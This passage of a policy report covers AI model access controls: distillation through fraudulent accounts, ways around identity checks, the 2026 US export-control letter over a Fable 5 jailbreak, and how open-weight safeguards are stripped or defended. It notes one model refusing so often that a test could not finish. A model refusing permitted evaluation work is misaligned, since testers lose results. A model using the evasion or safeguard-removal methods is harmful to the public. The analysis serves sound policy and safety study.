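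Defenders had a head start of thirteen days. That is long enough to find many flaws and fix some, but large organisations often need longer to test and install a fix. In June, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, after the administration agreed, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

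### 24,000 false accounts

The best evidence that customers can get past the ordinary checks comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on them. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

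The average is modest:

16,000,000 exchanges / 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months, 670 exchanges would come to about seven a day, fewer than many programmers send. A usage limit low enough to restrict these accounts would have affected ordinary customers first.

The average number of exchanges per account also differed widely between labs. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and the other two labs' accounts averaged around 570.

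Anthropic therefore had to look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Near-identical prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also used other technical details of the requests to identify specific DeepSeek researchers, and it matched such details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

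The labs bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell American models in places where the providers don't sell them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Some accounts were on cloud platforms that host Claude, so no single company saw all the traffic.

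This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, and the company used it to argue for export controls. Anthropic published no data that would let others check the attribution. But the account also makes Anthropic look bad, because all three labs got access even though its rules already barred them. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but over 13 million exchanges got through. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

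Strict identity checks would have made this much harder. If each person can verify only one account, a network of 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 people with documents and matching faces. Even OpenAI's original rule of one organisation per ID every 90 days would have required about 5,000 IDs to open that many accounts over a year. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for the account types the networks exploited most, which were education, start-ups and security research. Tightening checks on security researchers is awkward, because they are the people for whom providers most want to relax the rules.

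Distillation is also comparatively easy to spot because it needs so many answers. A hacking team that needs 6,700 exchanges for an operation could spread them over ten accounts at the same average rate. Its questions would vary with the work instead of repeating a template, so most of the patterns that exposed the distilling labs would be missing.

### Why a government can pass the checks

A passport shows its holder's name, date of birth, nationality and photograph, but not who pays their salary or what they intend to do. An intelligence officer can hold a genuine passport, and so can a student whom the officer pays to open an account. Providers don't always know even what a passport would show. In June 2026, when US export controls made nationality matter, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

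A front company gets an intelligence officer past business verification because most of what it tells the provider is true. It can have a registered office, a tax number, a director with a clean record and some real customers. If it sells security testing, it has a natural reason to want a model that writes exploits. A reviewer could ask for references or past reports, but an intelligence service, unlike most criminal gangs, can spend years building that history.

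Buying through a reseller takes less preparation. The buyer needs no documents, pays in local currency and is hidden among the reseller's other customers. But the reseller can read every request and answer, so a careful hacking service would avoid sending it anything secret. For such a service, stealing a verified account may be simplest, since it takes little effort beyond its usual work.

Governments can afford to set up front companies, but they risk exposure when they use them. When a provider bans a front company, the intelligence agency behind it loses the time it put into the cover, and investigators may trace its other covers through the same address or bank. The agency has to decide whether the closed model is worth that risk when it could run an open-weight model without identifying itself to anyone. Identity checks therefore matter most where the closed model is much better. For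 routine work, an agency can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so the checks mainly affect honest customers.

### What the checks cost everyone else

TechRadar reported that after Anthropic's announcement, some users feared the company might store their data and use it for other purposes. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a verified account connects those questions to a legal name. Anthropic says it uses the identity documents only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on them. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, so its promise offers little reassurance to a dissident whose own government can make such a demand.

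An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Organization Verification Policy*, says OpenAI uses Persona too. A specialist probably protects such files better than each lab would on its own, and Anthropic says its contract limits what Persona may do with them. But a collection of passports and selfies from people who work with advanced AI is an obvious target for the agencies that the checks are meant to keep out. Victims of a leak could not change their faces as they would a stolen password.

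Legitimate researchers from unsupported countries have the strongest complaint. A user opened the *Organization Verification Policy* thread to ask whether a Russian passport disqualifies someone wherever they live. OpenAI's rules require an ID from a supported country but also accept residence permits, so a Russian researcher in Berlin may be able to verify, while one in Novosibirsk cannot. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, another user reports being rejected on the first attempt, with no chance to retry. These are only two posts, but OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details of a decision.

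OpenAI replies that people it turns down keep their existing access, and that clear criteria are fairer than personal judgement about who deserves a strong model. The first point is true, but it does not help a researcher whose work needs the restricted model. The second depends on the criteria being right, and people who cannot find out why they failed a check cannot show that it was wrong. Researchers who are turned down are likely to use open-weight models instead, so some legitimate security work moves to where the American providers cannot see it.

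### The proposed rule for cloud providers

Companies do all these checks voluntarily. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed making customer checks a legal duty in a related business, renting out computers. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

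The proposal was based on two presidential orders. The identity checks came from an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting rules for AI training came from Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether the agency has acted on the proposal since.

The proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose, which describes a rented server better than an API for a finished model. It would therefore have done little about false Claude accounts. It would have reached foreigners who rent American hardware to run open-weight models, and a cloud company would at least have had a verified name for each. It would not have covered a government that used its own servers or a Chinese cloud company.

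## Can export controls keep a hosted model from foreign users?

In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by sending a letter rather than writing a public rule like the one BIS had proposed for cloud companies. He relied on export control law, which mainly governs goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country. Customers could use the models only by sending requests to a server, so it was unclear whether anything had been exported.

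### How the law works

The main US export control rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover physical goods, software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's ECCN, its destination, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

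US law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. US citizens and green-card holders don't count as foreign persons. For example, a company in Ohio that makes a listed machine tool that can also shape missile parts may need a licence to ship the tool to Shanghai, and another to email the design drawings there. If it shows the drawings to a Chinese engineer in its Ohio office, the law treats this as an export to China too.

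BIS can also require a licence for an item that isn't on the list if it sees a risk in a particular user or use. It can do this with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without a draft or public comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026).

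The Bureau of Industry and Security first added model weights to the Commerce Control List in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models under a new entry, ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, though many accounts describe the 2025 announcement as the rule's repeal. The entry was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Even if enforced, it would have done little to keep foreign customers from using a hosted model, because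 it covered weights, which those customers never receive.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

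Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

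Fortune (2026) reports that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, then met Lutnick and other senior officials, who told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", but Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick's letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

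Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

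### What went wrong with Fable's safeguards

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In his account, as Rozenshtein relays it, a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak resulted in the "operability of a cyber weapon". He presented the export control as a last resort, and InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the fault and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

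Press reports identified the trusted company as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found the bypass. At the hearing in July, Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic agreed that someone had got past one of its safeguards but disputed that this mattered much. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same material to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7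 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so if Anthropic's tests are right, anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it could already get the help that prompted the government to act.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, with its newest product switched off and a stock market listing ahead, so it had a strong reason to want this result. But it named the models it used, so others who have the Amazon report can repeat the comparison. The government's more alarming account is harder to check because Lutnick's letter contained no details. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined Fable's safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

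Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for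 every foreigner in the world, as the letter did, including civilians in countries such as Canada.

Neither provision helps the government unless giving someone access to a model counts as an export. To export to a user abroad, the company has to send something controlled out of the country, and to export to a foreigner in the United States, it has to "release" technology or source code to that person. Ordinary use of a hosted model does not obviously involve either, because the weights stay where they are and the user gets back only text.

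Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the case against the government. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology. A brief look at an item doesn't necessarily do that, and potential access alone doesn't count. A Fable user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or source code. The user is more like a customer who buys a finished part from the Ohio factory than an engineer who studies the drawings for the machine that cut it.

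Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website. The House seems to have read the law the same way, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access.

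The government's position is much stronger for people who handle the weights themselves. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat the weights as technology, so letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work directly with them is probably a deemed export. This covers only some of Anthropic's staff, but Rozenshtein points out that those staff may include the researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

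Rozenshtein also suggests a way around the problem of release, which is to treat the model's answers as technology. If a foreign user asks for help building hacking software that is on the control list, and the model provides it, the answer might qualify because it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. The company would clearly have released that answer, since the user can read it on the screen.

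This theory is plausible for a small class of answers. As the Harvard essay points out, it does not fit Lutnick's letter well, because he restricted two models by name and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. A ban on access also covers answers the model has not yet written, which looks like the potential access that BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein acknowledges this difficulty and writes that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how bad the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

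The Commerce Department could argue that giving foreign users access to a hosted model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can copy the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could weaken American chip controls.

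The Harvard essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The definition of a deemed export covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source from the object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

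This seems right as a reading of the current rules, but it is a weaker argument for leaving them unchanged, because labs do distil American models on a large scale. Even so, a rule to stop distillation would not need to look like the June letter. It could apply only to bulk use, which would exempt the accountant in Toronto. It would also have to cover every strong closed model, since a lab that loses access to one can distil another.

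The government might instead have tried sanctions law, which the Treasury administers and which already bars certain cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, this would have had an even weaker legal basis. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, they asked whether his department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it treats something as an emerging technology subject to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

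On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to throw out the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, but it dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether it did. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

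### What the letter reached and what it missed

The letter was very effective at stopping people from using a hosted model. It came three days after the release, and both models were unavailable by that evening. BIS's proposed rule for cloud companies, by contrast, was still unfinished after more than a year. The letter also gave the government bargaining power, since Anthropic restored access to its models only after making promises about future ones.

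This speed depended on Anthropic having kept the weights. Had it published them on 9 June, the letter would have come too late.

The ban largely hurt people the government had no dispute with. American customers lost access to both models along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Baran mentions more than 100 security researchers who publicly objected that the ban was hindering defensive work.

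A longer ban would also have caused problems for companies that build on these models. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's internal tools may send requests to the newest model without any employee choosing it. To comply, the company would have to trace each of these routes and check whether a foreign employee, contractor or affiliate could use it, including those who work in the United States.

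Better identity checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but filtering users by nationality would still have shut out a French hospital's security team.

The letter also did not cover comparable models. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The four House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, also had the ability that worried him, and whether his department had judged them all by the same standard.

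The ban therefore probably changed little for a hostile government. If it had been using Fable 5 through a false account, it could switch to GPT-5.5 that evening or run Kimi K2.7 on its own machines. It would have lost whatever Fable did better, but Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards prevent the model from offering any unique help with attacks. Mythos 5 was more valuable, but only a small group of vetted partners had it. Such a control would do more against an adversary that was already using a closed model far ahead of anything it could download.

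### The rules since June

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since issued a public rule on remote access, but it does not restrict who may query a hosted model. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The "technology" in the title means chips and servers in data centres that customers use remotely. The rule also removed ECCN 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, even closed ones.

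No public rule or statute since June appears to cover foreign access to hosted models. Kessler described an executive order of 2 June as the current framework. The framework is voluntary and lets developers show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

Mayer Brown describes a more orderly option, in which BIS could put models above a stated technical threshold into ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would know in advance whether a model was covered, and the same threshold would apply to all of them. Listing a model there would not settle whether the model's reply to a foreign user is an export, so BIS would probably still need something like the Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress at the end of June.

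Some members of Congress want to give the government a more direct power. A House bill from July would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another House bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee to take it up in late August, amid efforts to amend it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Neither appears to have become law. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

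For now, the government can still send another letter. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next lab to cooperate if it did not come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict the spread of models from labs that ignored the June executive order, and that the industry now knew this.

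## Do any safeguards last once the weights are published?

Kessler's warning matters to a lab that can still withdraw its model. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so its protections have to be in the weights at release and survive any changes people make later.

Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can remove a model's refusal training at little cost. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, from August 2026, describes how the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models. The researchers could modify all 21 to bypass their safety protections.

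Once the weights are published, attackers have a large advantage over the developer. The developer has to choose its defences before release and guess which of many possible changes people will make to the weights. An attacker needs only one change that works and can try as many as their hardware allows, with nobody watching. If an attempt ruins the model, the attacker can start again from the original file.

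New defences are hard to trust. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the best defences added after a model's main training last only several hundred steps, or small adjustments of the weights, when other teams attack them. A defence that resists one kind of change may also fail against another, and no set of tests yet covers them all. They argue that people can undo any safeguard with enough data and further training, so a defence can only increase the amount required.

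### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most durable defence so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and mostly changes how the model uses it. If the material was left out, an attacker has to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text on topics related to biological weapons. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed about 92% of documents without further review. A small classifier then judged the rest. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught. The two-stage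 filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The tests covered harmless knowledge that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need. When the filtered models could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their abilities outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their filtered models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after training. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on Wikipedia articles, while the added defences soon stopped working. Many companies adapt models by training them on harmless text of their own, so a defence that fails this test could be removed by accident.

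Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it costs little. The researchers' four attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $5 per chip-hour, one attack comes to

17 hours × 2 chips × $5 / 4 attacks ≈ $43.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) round this up to $50 and put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100.

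That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it may be the main obstacle. The harmless collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That difficulty could stop an amateur, but a government with a weapons programme already employs people who could write the text.

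Maiwald and colleagues also studied a case where the missing data was available. Protein language models are trained on protein sequences instead of prose, and biologists usually publish their weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave, and larger models lost more of this ability. Training on the removed sequences then restored almost all of it. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost at most about $80 in computing.

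An attacker may be able to supply the filtered information in a prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts provided in the prompt. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model, which limits the harm. But finding the right papers takes expertise too, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a field can search its literature as well as a model trained on it.

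Two newer techniques are meant to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Both studies used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise useful article may contain a few unwanted words. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

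*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. The largest model tested, with about 1 billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was about twentyfold in this model but only threefold in the smallest, so it may keep growing with size. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of sixteen novels, and the method was not tested near the size of Kimi K3, which has about 2,700 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

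### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when the harm depends on precise facts found in a small part of the training data. This is true of much of weapons biology, and presumably of chemistry too. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can't prevent general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, because a model needs no special knowledge to show them. Filtering probably can't prevent propaganda either, since propaganda mainly requires fluent, persuasive prose, and a model that couldn't write such prose would have little use.

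Hacking is hard to safeguard against because most of the skill is ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a mail server, a model has to read code, work out how it handles unusual input and write small programs to test its guesses. Paying customers want these abilities. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of the conflict between safety and commercial value. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence.

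Moonshot reportedly removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. That may make the model less skilled at cyberattacks, but it can still program, and further training could restore some of the missing hacking skill.

### Unlearning and partial release

A developer has to filter its data before the most expensive part of training. Unlearning uses further training to remove a body of knowledge from an existing model. Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes hard to reverse, for example by simulating attacks and adjusting the model until it withstands them.

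Unlearning has worked poorly as a lasting safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which ten examples on unrelated topics were enough. The usual explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without deleting it. Casper and colleagues add that when a defence of this kind holds for longer, the model tends to lose general knowledge and fluency as well.

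These methods can still complement filtering. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing in response to harmful material. In the tests that supplied models with biology abstracts, it kept them from using that text, which filtering could not do. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood the combination of further training and supplied text. Unlearning also needs a topic with clear boundaries, so it is likely to work better for biology than for hacking.

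A developer could also publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous part. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that keep chosen kinds of knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can switch off. The developer could leave a module out of the published weights and still offer the complete model to vetted customers on its own servers. Roland and colleagues found that one such model could replace several models, each trained with a different category of data filtered out. Their largest model had 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in Claude. It warns that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and hacking is a likely example.

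A developer could also keep some of the network's layers on its own servers so that a downloaded copy would not run alone, though such a model would not really be open-weight. Casper and colleagues point out that the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers.

Staged release only delays public access to the weights, so its only lasting benefit is what people fix or learn before publication. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, vetted security partners evaluated it first. Z.AI then widened access, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. Such a delay helps more against hacking than against biological threats, because software makers can use the time to find and fix flaws, while a new vaccine takes much longer to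 develop than a patch.

### Testing the worst case

Even if no safeguard is sure to last, a developer can measure what its model could do without one. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but lacks the means to train such a model from scratch.

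The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data. They trained another for hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to find text hidden in a program or system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach it in biology or hacking. OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

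To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three, though the two scored about the same on outside tests by SecureBio. The hacking version never scored higher than o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

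The extra hacking practice hardly helped. The model failed mostly because of weak general skills: it managed its time badly, misused tools and stopped too early. This is more evidence that hacking skill depends largely on general ability, and models have become much better at these general skills since 2025.

The biology version of gpt-oss was generally stronger than the rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But on most tests, at least one rival already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI had not given the rivals the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become.

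The study also showed that filtering can fall short. OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the data on a topic is evidently much less effective than removing it.

If developers compare a model only with its rivals, they can use each release to justify the next, slightly more dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold helps because it does not change when a competitor releases a model. But OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own model against it, and other labs can choose a higher one or none.

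### What the licences forbid

Developers can also attach legal conditions to a download. The terms of some well-known releases from 2025 differ widely:

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Z.AI's GLM-4.5 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |
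| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | A short usage policy asks users to obey applicable law |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Meta's own | Bans many uses, including military ones; the largest companies need separate permission |

Only Meta's terms list in detail what people may not do with the model. An army that used Llama 4 to plan strikes would break those terms, but Meta has no practical way to enforce them against a foreign army. DeepSeek-R1's licence does not prohibit this use.

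Restrictions on use can also disappear as a model spreads. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload altered versions do not reliably carry over the original restrictions, so later users may never see them. The restrictions matter more to hosting companies, which have customers and assets to lose.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge these defences only if developers describe them. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations whose 2025 models had the most Hugging Face downloads by October 2025, then read the documents for each one's most popular model. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, from a sentence or two for Qwen3 to a full section for IBM's Granite. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered copies of its model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5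 mentioned none of the safeguards in the survey, though the developers may have done work they did not report.

In a safety framework, a company says what it will test and how it will respond to dangerous results. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. OpenAI and Meta both have one, and Tse and colleagues cite Meta's as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped.

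DeepSeek submitted R1 to peer review at *Nature*, which Tse and colleagues count as good practice. They also take a warning from the published paper that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model's harmful answers more practical to carry out, and that further training can weaken the model's protections.

Moonshot's reported removal of hacking data is harder to assess, because outsiders would need to know what the company removed and how much further training it takes to restore the lost skill.

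Z.AI's record is mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It also reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese models, but the model accepted SaferAI's tasks without being tricked.

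Z.AI has since staged the release of GLM-5.3 and helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Only green models qualify for full release of their weights. Under the framework, developers should also treat worst-case testing like OpenAI's as necessary before an open release.

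## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

Access controls on closed models can restrict only the abilities that open-weight models lack, so their value depends on how far ahead the closed models are. Testers have studied hacking most, and their estimates from autumn 2026 put the strongest open-weight model they had tested four to seven months behind closed models.

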